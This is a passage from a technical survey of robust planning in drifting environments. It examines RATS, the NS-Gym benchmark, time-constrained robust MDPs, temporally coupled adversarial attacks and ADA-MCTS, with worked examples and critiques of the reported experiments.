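On a small map, storing values reduces computation much more. In the relaxed set, a decision node's value depends only on its state and depth, not on the path that led there. With ten states, the full tree has 2.56 million decision nodes at depth four, but they take at most ten different values. A planner that stores each value the first time it computes it needs to evaluate 164 chance nodes instead of 10.5 million. Even if it solves the exact minimum at each one by trying 30 values of the Lagrange multiplier, it needs roughly half a million operations per decision. The exponential growth in computation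 therefore comes from searching a tree instead of using a table of states and depths, not from making the plan robust to drift.

The table is impractical when there are too many states to list. Lecarpentier and Rachelson call RATS computationally intensive and leave larger problems to future work. In *Act as You Learn* (2024), Luo and colleagues keep the minimum at chance nodes and the maximum at decision nodes but grow the tree by Monte Carlo sampling, so the planner doesn't have to expand every branch.

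### Values at the leaves

Unless every branch reaches the end of the run, RATS needs a heuristic to estimate the values of its leaves. By Property 5, if every leaf value is within $\delta$ of the correct relaxed value, the values at the root are within $\gamma^{d_{\max}}\delta$. This is because each level of the tree multiplies the error by $\gamma$, and taking an average, a minimum or a maximum cannot increase it. The argument assumes that the minimum at chance nodes is computed exactly.

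This protection is weak for trees of a practical depth. If rewards stay between −1 and 1 even in the worst case, and $\gamma=0.9$, then assigning every leaf a value of zero gives $\delta\le10$. At depth six, the error at the root can still be 5.3. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the planner has to look 44 moves ahead. With ten states and four actions, the full tree would have about $10^{70}$ leaves, but filling a table indexed by state and depth would take only 1,724 minimisations.

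Lecarpentier and Rachelson suggest a better guess than zero. The planner simulates some policy $\pi$ in the current snapshot, averages the returns to estimate its value $\hat U_0(s)$, and subtracts the largest drop that Property 6 allows by depth $k$:

$$H(s)=\hat U_0(s)-\frac{k\,L_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

They intend this as a worst-case estimate, but it inherits the flaw in Property 6, so a leaf's estimated value can be far too high where values change steeply between neighbouring states.

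Even where Property 6 holds, the heuristic allows for drift only up to the leaf and assumes the environment stops changing there, so it can overestimate the leaf's value. For example, in a problem with one state whose reward can fall by $L_r=0.01$ per step, the heuristic at depth six with $\gamma=0.9$ subtracts 6 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.6. The correct deduction is about 1.5, because the reward can keep falling after the sixth step. The heuristic can also underestimate the leaf's value if $\pi$ is a poor policy, such as choosing actions at random, because the value of $\pi$ may be far below what the agent could earn.

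The deduction also does little to make the agent careful. It is the same for every leaf at a given depth, so if no branch ends early, it lowers all the root values equally and leaves the choice of action unchanged. If some branches do end early, the deduction can make a bad ending look better than continuing. Suppose the robot in the depth-two tree applies $L_R=0.2$ everywhere. Each unfinished leaf loses 2 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 4, so turning back towards the left bridge is worth −2.65. The robot would therefore prefer to step straight off the plank into the water, which ends the run at −1.

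Lecarpentier and Rachelson's bridge test avoids this problem because a search depth of six lets every leaf be the end of a run. With their setting of $L_p=1$, the deduction at that depth would otherwise have been at least 60, even though all values must lie between −10 and 10.

To get a guarantee, a planner can give unfinished leaves the lowest return the task allows, which is −1 on the bridge and −10 in general for these rewards and this discount factor. The value at the root is then a true lower bound, provided that the chance nodes use the exact minimum and the bounds cover the real drift. At a depth of 44, this value is at most 0.2 below the relaxed worst-case value.

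## Tests of risk-averse tree search in grid worlds

The evidence on how RATS performs comes from one small map in the 2019 paper and three in a later benchmark by a different group.

### The 2019 bridge experiment

Lecarpentier and Rachelson's map has the same rules as the simplified two-bridge map, but with holes instead of water. The right-hand goal is again the closer one. At step 0 every move works as intended. After that, a move left or right becomes increasingly likely to carry the agent up or down instead, until each of these slips has a probability of 0.45 and the intended move has a probability of only 0.1. The parameter $\varepsilon$ controls how the slipping is divided between the bridges, with only the left bridge becoming slippery at $\varepsilon=0$ and only the right one at $\varepsilon=1$.

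RATS searched six moves deep with $\gamma=0.9$ and a loose drift bound of $L_p=1$. A slip lands the agent two cells from its target, so the Wasserstein distance between the dry map and the iciest one is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 cells, and the environment could change from dry to iciest in two steps without exceeding the bound.

The experiment compared RATS with a snapshot planner and one given the true future model of the environment. Lecarpentier and Rachelson report in their appendix that each planner ran on a laptop for 96 episodes of at most ten moves. The table shows average returns, with the average of the worst 5% of runs in brackets.

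| Bridge that becomes slippery | RATS | Snapshot planner | Planner that knows the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ($\varepsilon=0$) | −0.026 (−0.81) | 0.48 (−0.90) | 0.47 (−0.90) |
| Both ($\varepsilon=0.5$) | −0.032 (−0.81) | −0.46 (−0.90) | −0.077 (−0.81) |
| Right ($\varepsilon=1$) | 0.67 (0.095) | −0.78 (−0.90) | 0.66 (−0.033) |

At step 0 RATS always goes left and the snapshot planner always goes right, so RATS earns 1.45 more than the snapshot planner when the right bridge ices over and 0.51 less when the left one does. The snapshot planner is therefore the better choice only if the left bridge is more than about 74% likely to be the one that ices over. When both bridges ice over, even the planner that knows the future earns slightly below zero, and RATS does about as well. The planner that knows the future should have the highest average in every row, but it is always slightly behind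 one of the others, so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson emphasise that RATS always does best in the worst 5% of runs, although at $\varepsilon=0.5$ it only ties. Its advantage is slight in the first two rows. The first move never slips, so the earliest possible fall is on the second move, with a discounted penalty of 0.90. For a fall on the third move, the penalty is 0.81. The worst RATS runs seem to have ended in a hole too, one move later. Caution clearly improved the worst outcomes only when the right bridge iced over, and even that result rests on about five runs, the worst 5% of 96.

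The results also don't quite fit the description of the map. At $\varepsilon=0$ the right bridge should stay dry, so a planner that goes right should always reach the goal, yet the snapshot planner's worst runs ended in a hole. At $\varepsilon=1$ the left bridge should be dry, yet RATS's returns vary even though it goes left. The agent must have sometimes slipped on the side that was meant to be safe.

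### What the reviewers missed

The NeurIPS reviewers of Lecarpentier and Rachelson's paper disagreed about how much this experiment proved. One wrote that RATS performed similarly to the planner that knew the future, which is true of the last two rows but not of the first. Another liked the small map because it made the planners' behaviour easy to analyse, but was disappointed that the experiment included none of the many methods in the paper's survey of related work. A third wanted a comparison with robust-MDP methods and some practical instances of the problem.

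The experiment lacks a natural baseline, a robust planner with a fixed uncertainty set, so it can't separate the benefit of widening the set over time from the benefit of caution in general. On this map, a simple rule of going left might have done as well as RATS.

The reviewers also wanted experiments with different heuristics for the leaves, which the paper discusses at length but never tests. It does not include the brute-force check of the relaxed set that one reviewer requested either.

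### The NS-Gym benchmark

The benchmark that Keplinger and colleagues published with NS-Gym at NeurIPS 2025 supplied some rivals, though no planner with a fixed uncertainty set. It compares RATS with five other algorithms:

- plain Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS)
- AlphaZero, which guides its tree search with a neural network, trained here on the environment before the change
- double deep Q-learning (DDQN), a neural network that picks actions without any search
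- PA-MCTS and ADA-MCTS, two tree-search methods designed for environments that have changed

Keplinger and colleagues ran RATS on three maps and scored it by total undiscounted reward. On Frozen Lake, reaching the goal within 100 moves gives a reward of 1 and any other outcome gives 0, so the average score is the success rate. The Bridge keeps the rewards of +1 and −1, with a limit of 200 moves. Cliff Walking has the same limit, and its rewards are 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary step, and −100 for each fall, which also sends the agent back to the start. RATS does not apply to the fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, because its states are continuous.

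Every test changes the probability that a move goes in the intended direction. In the single-change tests, this probability starts at 0.7 on the lake and the bridge and at 1 on the cliff, then jumps to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 after the first move. In the continuous tests, it starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 a move for three moves on the lake, by 0.1 a move on the bridge, and by 0.02 a move for ten moves on the cliff. Only planners with notification get up-to-date snapshots.

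A selection of the average scores shows how much the results depend on the map:

| Map and change | Notified? | RATS | MCTS | AlphaZero | DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, 0.7 to 0.4 at once | No | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Lake, 0.7 to 0.8 at once | No | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Lake, 1 to 0.4 in steps | Yes | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Bridge, 0.7 to 0.4 at once | No | −0.98 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.82 |
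| Bridge, 0.7 to 0.4 at once | Yes | 0.34 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.82 |
| Bridge, 0.7 to 0.8 at once | No | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.92 | −0.72 |
| Bridge, falling in steps | Yes | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.60 | −0.44 |
| Cliff, 1 to 0.8 at once | Yes | −246 | −847 | 63 | −21 |
| Cliff, 1 to 0.8 in steps | Yes | −933 | −847 | 78 | −138 |

### Why the lake suits a cautious planner

RATS had the best score in seven of the eight Frozen Lake settings, and ADA-MCTS beat it in the other by 0.67 to 0.60. The highest score for RATS was 0.97, against 0.53 for plain tree search, but in that test the chance of moving as intended rose from 0.7 to 0.8, which made the lake easier, and DDQN reached 0.91 without planning. The test in which this chance gradually fell to 0.4 is better evidence for RATS, because the lake became much more slippery and no other method scored above 0.25 with notification.

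The rules of the lake favor caution. The agent can slip only sideways, so when there is a hole on one side, it can step directly away with no risk of landing in it. This also moves it farther from the hole, so the imagined adversary has to use more of its Wasserstein budget to push it in. Detours carry no penalty as long as the agent reaches the goal within 100 moves. Keplinger and colleagues similarly suggest that risk-averse methods do well on the lake because an agent there is more exposed to unpredictable moves than on the other maps.

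### Standing still on the bridge and the cliff

On the Bridge, RATS seems to have failed at 0.8 because it avoided crossing. The standard errors of its lake scores imply about 100 runs per setting. If the Bridge also had 100 runs, its average score of −0.01, with a standard error of 0.01, fits one fall and 99 runs that hit the 200-move limit. An even split between goals and holes would also average about 0, but with a standard error of 0.10. With notification, the score is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.03, which fits eight successes and 92 runs that reached neither a goal nor a hole.

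Once the ground is slippery, every route to a goal on this map risks a fall, while waiting carries no penalty. A planner will therefore wait rather than risk a −1 if the goal is too far away to appear in its tree. With notification, RATS did worse as the ground became less slippery, scoring 0.34 at 0.4, 0.30 at 0.6 and 0.08 at 0.8, possibly because an agent on slipperier ground can't stay put for long, and once it slips close to a goal, its best plan is to finish the crossing.

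On Cliff Walking, an agent that wanders for 200 moves without falling scores −200. RATS scored close to that, −246, after a sudden change to 0.8, so it probably spent most runs avoiding the edge without reaching the goal. Caution lowers the score more here because every step subtracts 1. It also cannot remove the risk of falling, since slips on this map can go backwards as well as sideways, and the start on the standard map is right beside the cliff. An agent returned to the start after a fall could therefore fall again on its next move.

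RATS's score of −933 under continuous change is more likely due to some difference in how RATS was set up or run than to the drift itself. The score requires an average of at least seven falls per run, which caution does not explain. After ten moves, the continuous test has the same slip probabilities as the test with a single change to 0.8, and with notification the planner has the same up-to-date model in both. Its scores should therefore be similar, and plain tree search did get −847 in each. RATS's two scores differed by 687 points, while no other method's differed by more than about 120.

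Notification also had uneven effects. Keplinger and colleagues conclude that it generally helps, and on the Bridge at 0.4 it raised RATS's score from −0.98 to 0.34. RATS is especially vulnerable to an outdated snapshot because it assumes the snapshot is correct for the present move. On Cliff Walking, however, RATS scored lower with notification in all four settings. AlphaZero reached a goal in every run of the continuous Bridge test without notification, but averaged 0.60 with it.

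Some of the errors reported for other methods are also puzzling. Plain tree search has an error of 0.56 in one Bridge setting, but with scores between −1 and 1, the standard error over 100 runs can't be much above 0.1. The large gaps on the lake and the cliff are safe to interpret, but small differences on the Bridge may not be.

### How far the benchmark tests RATS itself

Keplinger and colleagues ran RATS three moves deep with $\gamma=0.99$, so 97% of any error in the leaf values can reach the root, compared with 53% for a tree six moves deep with $\gamma=0.9$. On the standard Cliff Walking map the goal is 13 moves from the start, so a three-move tree does not reach it, and the agent depends on its heuristic for direction. AlphaZero's network provides learned values for distant states, which probably explains much of its lead on the Bridge and the cliff. The benchmark lists the depth and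 discount factor for RATS but no heuristic, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor performance comes from planning for the worst case.

It does not list a drift bound $L_p$ either, so nobody can check whether a jump from 0.7 to 0.4 stays within the drift that RATS was guarding against. Even if it does, the single-change tests suit the method poorly. The environment jumps once and then stays the same, so a planner that has the new model spends the rest of the run guarding against drift that never happens. Only the continuous tests with notification combine gradual change with an up-to-date snapshot. In those tests, RATS came first on the lake, second on the bridge and last on the cliff.

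The benchmark's tables rank algorithms by average score, but RATS is designed to maximize the worst-case return. It could achieve this while giving up some average return, so testing it requires the lower end of each return distribution, which the 2019 table reports.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about large state spaces. The standard Cliff Walking map has only 48 cells. If the search stored values instead of building a full tree, searching six moves deep on this map would take fewer than a thousand minimisations, so the benchmark could have tested a deeper search.

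The experiments also do not measure how quickly performance falls as the real drift rises above an $L_p$ deliberately set too low. Anyone using the method would want to know this, because they will have to estimate the bound.

Keplinger and colleagues released version 1.1.0 of NS-Gym in November 2026 and maintain a leaderboard for it. The *Competitions* list for AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems, includes an NS-Gym contest for agents that detect changes, adapt to them and recover. RATS cannot detect changes, so an entry based on it would need a separate component to keep its snapshot current.

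All of these tests use simulated environments, and the experimenters chose how those environments change. Neither set of experiments includes the glider or the city traffic that motivated the method. Only measurements of real wind or congestion would show whether a drift bound small enough to be useful holds in those settings.

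## Time-constrained robust MDPs: keeping the step-by-step limit

In the trading problem, the planner found the true worst case only when the limit applied to the price itself, instead of to each state and action separately. Zouitine and colleagues, who include Emmanuel Rachelson, one of the two inventors of RATS, do the same for physical systems. In their time-constrained robust MDP, a few physical parameters determine every transition probability. For a pendulum these might be its mass and the length of its rod. They form a vector $\psi$, which stays in a known region $\Psi$ and moves by at most $L$ per step:

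$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L .$$

### One wind over two ledges

Suppose a robot has to cross two ledges, one move each. A number $w$ between −1 and 1 gives the wind's direction and strength. A west wind ($w>0$) blows the robot off the first ledge with probability $0.5w$ but is harmless on the second. An east wind ($w<0$) blows it off the second ledge with probability $0.5|w|$ but is harmless on the first. The air is still now ($w=0$), and $w$ can change by at most 0.2 before each move.

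The relaxed set used by RATS allows a west wind of 0.2 on the first ledge and an east wind of 0.4 on the second, so the worst-case chance of getting across is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A step-by-step limit applied separately to each state and action gives the same probability, because the ledges are different states. But a real wind cannot swing from 0.2 west to 0.4 east in one step.

A shared parameter breaks rectangularity, because the adversary can no longer choose the model for one ledge without affecting the other. This alone does not make the worst case milder. Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary chooses again at every step, after seeing the current state and action, any uncertainty set has the same worst case as its rectangular extension. Each step uses the model for only one state and action, so the adversary can pick the worst parameter for that pair and a different one at the next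 step. If the wind can take any value at each step, the robot's worst-case chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the wind can start at any value but never changes, it is dangerous at only one ledge and the chance is 0.5. According to Zouitine and colleagues, most deep-learning methods for robust control use shared physical parameters but let the adversary reset them at every step, so they do not get the milder worst case of a fixed parameter.

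### Adding the parameter to the state

To enforce the limit exactly, Zouitine and colleagues make $\psi$ part of the state and let the adversary choose only an increment $b$ with $\|b\|\le L$. The set of allowed increments is the same at every step, so the problem becomes stationary again. The Bellman operator is

$$v_{n+1}(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\|b\|\le L}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,\psi)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_{\psi+b}(s'\mid s,a)\,v_n(s',\psi+b)\Big].$$

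The new parameter $\psi+b$ appears twice in the backup because it sets the transition probabilities for this move and is the starting point for the adversary's next increment. The adversary therefore trades off the harm an increment does now against the harm it makes possible later. Near the edge of $\Psi$, the adversary can choose only increments that keep the parameter inside $\Psi$.

For the two ledges, the backup starts with the second one. If the wind is −0.2, 0 or 0.2 when the robot gets there, the adversary shifts it east by 0.2 and the robot survives with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The adversary's options on the first ledge are then:

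| Increment | Survives first ledge | Worst case on second ledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 towards the east | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| None | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 towards the west | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The adversary does best by causing no harm on the first ledge and letting an east wind build up for the second. In the true worst case, the robot succeeds with probability 0.8, so it should cross the ledges rather than take a detour that succeeds with probability 0.75. A planner that uses the relaxed set would take the detour.

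In the operator, the minimum is outside the sum over actions, so the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but not which action the agent will draw. The best policy may therefore have to randomise, as with s-rectangular sets. In the training algorithm, however, the adversary sees the action.

### Why the iteration converges

Suppose two value tables differ by at most $\Delta$ in every entry. For a fixed policy and increment, replacing one table with the other changes the right-hand side of the operator by at most $\gamma\Delta$, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest one. So the increment that is worst under the second table gives a value under the first table that is at most $\gamma\Delta$ above the second table's minimum. The first table's minimum is no higher than that value, so it is also at most $\gamma\Delta$ above the second table's minimum. Swapping the tables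 gives the same bound in the other direction, and taking the maximum over policies can't enlarge the difference. Each sweep therefore shrinks the largest gap between any two tables to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, and repeated sweeps converge to a single table.

Zouitine and colleagues note that this proof does not need rectangularity. Convergence does not need it, but convergence alone does not make the limit the true worst-case value. A backup over the two ledges that leaves the wind out of the state also converges, and with no bound on the wind it gives 0.25 even if the wind never changes. Here the limit is the true worst-case value because the adversary can choose a separate increment for every pair $(s,\psi)$, which makes the enlarged problem rectangular even though the original one is not.

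### What the larger state space costs

With ten grid values for each of three parameters, there are 1,000 combinations, and the planner needs a copy of every state for each one. The 48-cell cliff map would therefore grow to 48,000 states. Adding a whole transition model to the state would be far worse. With ten states, four actions and ten grid values for each free probability, the model would take $10^{360}$ grid points.

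Slow drift needs a finer grid, though. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced values are 0.11 apart. An adversary limited to $L=0.001$ could never reach the next value, so the planner would treat the environment as fixed. A grid with a spacing of 0.001 has about a billion combinations of three parameters. Interpolating between coarser grid points would avoid such a large grid but introduce some error. Zouitine and colleagues train neural networks instead, since the states in their experiments are continuous anyway.

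### When the agent cannot see the parameter

A robot may have no sensor for the friction of the ground or for wear in its own joints. Zouitine and colleagues therefore train three versions of the agent:

- Oracle-TC sees the state and $\psi$.
- Stacked-TC sees the current state, the previous state and the previous action, from which it may be able to guess $\psi$.
- Vanilla TC sees only the current state.

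Stacked-TC depends on the drift limit, because the last transition helps predict the next one only if $\psi$ has changed little in between. Even then, one transition can give a poor estimate of $\psi$. For example, a pendulum's last swing gives only one acceleration, which is not enough to work out both the mass and the rod length.

The convergence result leads to an optimal policy only for Oracle-TC. When $\psi$ is hidden, the game is partially observable. There may then be no optimal policy that depends on the current state alone, because earlier observations also carry information about $\psi$. The values may also fail to converge during training. For the other two versions, Zouitine and colleagues give Theorem 6.2, which bounds only how fast the worst-case return of a given policy can change.

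A policy that ignores $\psi$ is just a policy that acts the same way for every $\psi$, so the operator for that fixed policy still converges to the policy's worst-case value. Anyone with a simulator that reveals $\psi$ can, in principle, compute how badly a vanilla agent could do, but they no longer have a reliable way to find the best such agent.

The similar "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" model in Grand-Clément's notes has the same weakness. Its adversary may depart from a nominal model at most $k$ times in a run. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, which takes only $k+1$ copies of each state. But the agent has to know which transition probabilities applied at each past step, and it normally sees only the outcome. A robot that slips once cannot tell whether the chance of slipping was 0.1 or 0.2.

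All three versions need $\psi$ during training, because each of the adversary's moves starts from the current value of $\psi$. Zouitine and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, along with the assumption that a few parameters describe the dynamics accurately and stay inside a known region.

### Five simulated robots

The experiments use five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In four of them (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) a robot has to run, walk or hop, and in the fifth a humanoid has to stand up. Three parameters vary in each task, mostly the masses of body parts and the friction of the ground, and each is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The adversary's limit is $L=0.001$ per step, which is enough to move one parameter across its whole range over an episode of 1,000 steps.

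Zouitine and colleagues modified RARL and M2TD3, two methods that train an agent and an adversary against each other, by keeping each of the adversary's choices within $L$ of its last. They compared the modified methods with the originals, with TD3 (a standard learning method trained only on the default parameters) and with domain randomisation, which trains on randomly drawn parameters and aims for a good average. They trained each method for five million steps with each of ten random seeds. They then trained a new time-limited adversary against each finished agent for another five million steps, to look for the agent's worst case.

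Raw scores differ greatly between tasks, so the comparison uses a normalised score:

$$\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|}.$$

TD3 should therefore always score 0, and M2TD3 should always score 1. A score of 2 means that a method improved on TD3 by twice as much as M2TD3 did. The table gives averages over the five tasks. For the static worst case, Zouitine and colleagues ran each agent at 1,000 fixed parameter settings on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid.

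| Method | Sees $\psi$? | Worst slow drift | Worst fixed setting | Average fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3, time-limited (vanilla) | No | 2.90 ± 0.40 | 1.02 ± 0.68 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3, time-limited (stacked) | Guesses | 2.10 ± 0.55 | 0.58 ± 0.85 | 2.23 |
| M2TD3, time-limited (oracle) | Yes | 3.07 ± 0.81 | 0.39 ± 0.97 | 3.12 |
| M2TD3 | No | 1.00 ± 0.58 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with $\psi$ | Yes | 1.39 ± 0.31 | 1.31 ± 1.01 | 1.40 |
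| RARL, time-limited (vanilla) | No | 1.46 ± 0.60 | 0.92 ± 1.29 | 1.53 |
| Domain randomisation | No | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 |

Under slow drift, the vanilla version of M2TD3 with the step-by-step limit scores 2.90, against 1.00 for the original and 1.47 for domain randomisation. Letting the original method see $\psi$ raises its score only to 1.39. This small gain makes sense, because the adversary can reset $\psi$ at every step during training, so its current value doesn't help predict the next one. The limit also helps RARL, which scores −0.08 without it, but only enough to match domain randomisation. Agents with the limit each took about 16 hours to train on a desktop computer, about the same as M2TD3.

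Besides adding the limit, the time-constrained version of M2TD3 changes the adversary. The original keeps several candidates for the worst parameters and sometimes resets them, while Zouitine and colleagues used a single adversary network that takes the state, the action and $\psi$ as input. Some of the improvement may come from that change.

### Reading the error bars

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between training runs, averaged over the five tasks. An average of ten runs varies about a third as much as a single run, so the lead of 2.90 over 1.47 is much too large to be due to the choice of seeds.

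The normalisation is a bigger concern. It divides by the gap between M2TD3 and TD3, so a small gap inflates both the scores and their error bars. On Hopper the gap is only 343 points, so the vanilla agent's raw score of 2,511 becomes a normalised score of about 5. TD3 is also at a disadvantage there, because the default torso mass it trains on, 3.53, is outside the tested range of 0.1 to 3.0. For the humanoid's worst fixed setting, the gap is about 7,300 points but M2TD3's runs vary by about 24,300, so its normalised score is 1.00 ± 3.32.

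The humanoid's scores under slow drift are inconsistent either way they are read against the appendix, where M2TD3 has a raw score of 102,839 and TD3 has 104,877, so M2TD3's normalised score should be −1 instead of 1. Without the humanoid, the averages are 2.62 for the vanilla agent, 1.62 for domain randomisation and 1.00 for M2TD3, so their ranking holds. The stacked agent's average rises to 2.98, above the vanilla agent's, but only because it does better on Hopper and Walker. It is slightly behind on Ant and HalfCheetah, so guessing $\psi$ seems to help on some robots and not on others.

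### Fixed settings and fast changes

In the worst fixed setting, the vanilla agent and M2TD3 have nearly equal average scores, 1.02 and 1.00. The vanilla agent is ahead on four of the five tasks but fails on Ant, where its raw score is −271 and M2TD3's is 2,323.

The oracle version scores only 0.39, although it knows the parameters exactly. The difference from M2TD3 is roughly two standard errors, so it may be partly due to chance. But the oracle version has the highest average over all fixed settings, 3.12, so it seems to do badly only in a few extreme ones. A slow adversary may rarely produce those settings during training.

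Zouitine and colleagues argue that it is possible to plan for slow drift without losing robustness to a faster adversary. Under rectangularity, there is a worst-case adversary that keeps the transition probabilities for each state-action pair fixed over time, so it obeys any limit on how they change. This argument does not apply to shared parameters. On the two ledges, an adversary can follow the fixed rule "west wind on the first ledge, east wind on the second", but the wind still has to reverse when the robot moves between them.

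They also tested the agents with parameters that moved randomly by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the limit used in training. The vanilla version of M2TD3 beat the original on all five tasks. Domain randomisation beat the vanilla version on Ant (7,572 against 7,156), and plain TD3 came close to it on Hopper (1,944 against 2,157). Random movement is a much weaker test than an adversary with the same speed limit, so these results don't show what happens when the true worst-case drift is faster than the planner assumed.

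### Slow attacks on observations and actions

Liang and colleagues study an adversary that disturbs observations or actions instead of the physics. They call disturbances that can change only slowly "temporally coupled". Because the agent does not see the disturbance, they treat the problem from the start as a partially observable game.

Their method, GRAD, keeps one population of policies for the agent and another for the adversary. In each round it finds an approximate equilibrium between the two populations, which is a mixture of policies for each side that neither could improve on by switching to another policy in its population. It then trains a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture and adds it to that side's population. Liang and colleagues prove that this converges to an approximate equilibrium of the whole game if episodes have a fixed length and the agent has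 a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof does not cover their experiments, which use MuJoCo robots with continuous actions.

Against temporally coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest competing method's. On the humanoid task, its lead under attacks on actions was 40% with the limit on change between steps and 17% without it. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the populations may need several rounds of training.

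WocaR, an earlier robust method, kept its robots upright when the disturbance could change freely, but the robots tended to fall to one side when the disturbance had to change slowly. Unexpectedly, WocaR's performance improved as Liang and colleagues loosened the limit on change. Its true worst-case performance can't improve this way, because an adversary with a looser limit can still use every slow attack. The learned adversaries must have missed the best attacks when they had more freedom, and the tighter limit made those attacks easier to find.

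The same caution applies to the slow-drift scores in the table. Zouitine and colleagues checked that each adversary's training had levelled off, but an adversary can stop improving before it finds the worst possible drift. An agent's true worst-case score may therefore be lower than the one reported.

### Later work

*TCRL* (2026) applies temporally coupled attacks to constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent must also keep a cost, such as damage or risk, below a limit. The attacker disturbs observations, and the limit on how much the disturbance can change depends on the size of the previous one. This limit on change grows over time, so the attacker can build up to stronger disturbances without abrupt changes of direction. The growing limit makes the test demanding, but it is less useful as a drift bound because no single rate $L$ describes how fast the disturbance can change.

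Other recent work on uncertain physics sets no limit on how fast the dynamics change. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines two kinds of uncertainty. One is a Kullback–Leibler ball around the simulator's transition probabilities, chosen separately for each state and action. The other is a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, and training samples more often from those where the current policy does badly. The ball allows transitions to change arbitrarily from one step to the next, while each simulator keeps its parameters fixed. A slowly stretching rod falls between these two cases, and neither part lets a planner use knowledge of how slowly the rod stretches.

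## Planning after a change when the current model or policy is old

RATS needs an accurate model of the current environment. In *Act as You Learn*, Luo and colleagues object that agents rarely have one. When a city's traffic changes, for example, its emergency services must keep sending out vehicles while they learn the new travel times. Luo and colleagues also object to constant pessimism. An agent soon has data about the places it visits, and a planner that still guards against the worst case there gives up reward unnecessarily.

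Luo and colleagues also model change differently, as a sudden jump to a new MDP where the environment then stays. They argue that everyday variation in traffic already belongs in the ordinary model as randomness, and that models go out of date through sudden changes. The agent knows that a change has happened, perhaps from an anomaly detector, but not what has changed.

### Missing data and real randomness

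Their planner, Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search (ADA-MCTS), learns the new transitions with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. For a given state and action, the planner draws $N$ sets of weights. Each set $i$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for the next state. Two measures follow:

$$\text{lack of data}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2,\qquad \text{randomness}=\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i^2 ,$$

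where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. If three draws predict that a move will carry the robot 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 cells, the first measure is 0.01. If more data bring the predictions to 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, it drops to 0.0001. The second measure is the noise that would remain even with unlimited data, and the planner averages it over a group of states and actions.

The search compares the measures of lack of data and randomness with their values under the old model. If the measure of lack of data has risen by no more than 0.02 and the measure of randomness has not risen, the search draws the next state from the new model. Otherwise, it picks the worst next state reachable under the old model.

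Because the limit on randomness is zero, the agent may never stop being pessimistic. On two of the three test maps, a move succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise slips to either side with equal probability, so the variance of the agent's displacement, summed over both axes, is $1-p^2$. This variance rises from 0.51 in the original environment, where $p=0.7$, to 0.84 after a change to $p=0.4$. If a network estimates the noise correctly, its estimate will be higher than before, however much data it has, so the search will keep choosing worst outcomes. The same is true on the third map.

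The agent also needs several attempts at the task, because the network retrains only between episodes, at most once every five episodes, and only when it has at least 50 recorded moves from the new environment. A robot that crosses the bridge once would finish before the first retraining.

### A worst case without a drift bound

In its pessimistic mode, ADA-MCTS puts all the probability on the worst reachable state, with no drift bound to limit the shift. Suppose a move reaches a goal worth 1 with probability 0.99 and a hole worth −1 with probability 0.01. ADA-MCTS values the move at −1. If the hole is two cells from the goal, an adversary with a drift budget of 0.2 cells can raise the probability of reaching the hole only to 0.11, so the move is still worth 0.78.

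The rule can also be too optimistic. If the old model is deterministic, each action has only one reachable outcome, so the worst outcome is the expected one and the planner does not account for any risk. The published version of *Act as You Learn* suggests adding noise to the old model in this case when the agent detects a change. None of the experiments needed added noise, because every slip was already possible at $p=0.7$.

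Monte Carlo search can use a less extreme worst case. Dam and colleagues build uncertainty about both transitions and rewards into the backups of a sampled tree. They prove that the error at the root shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ simulations, so four times as many simulations halve the error. This rate is about the same as in ordinary Monte Carlo tree search.

### Tests after a sudden change

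Luo and colleagues tested ADA-MCTS on a 4 × 4 frozen lake, a cliff-walking map and a version of Lecarpentier and Rachelson's bridge with an extra hole. On the bridge, a slip sends the agent backwards. The probability of moving as intended started at 0.7 and changed to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 or 1, which gives 18 tests across the three maps. Some rival planners received the true new model, while others used an old one. The table shows average discounted returns for eight of the tests, where "old" means the network's estimate of the model before the change.

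| Map and new probability | ADA-MCTS | RATS, true model | RATS, old model | Plain search, true model | Plain search, old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 0.4 | 0.778 | 0.650 | 0.630 | 0.629 | −0.518 |
| Cliff, 1 | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.642 | −0.660 | −0.684 | −0.697 | −0.707 |
| Bridge, 0.9 | 0.109 | −0.071 | −0.044 | 0.245 | 0.135 |
| Bridge, 1 | 0.183 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
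| Lake, 0.4 | 0.426 | 0.401 | 0.225 | −0.882 | −0.892 |
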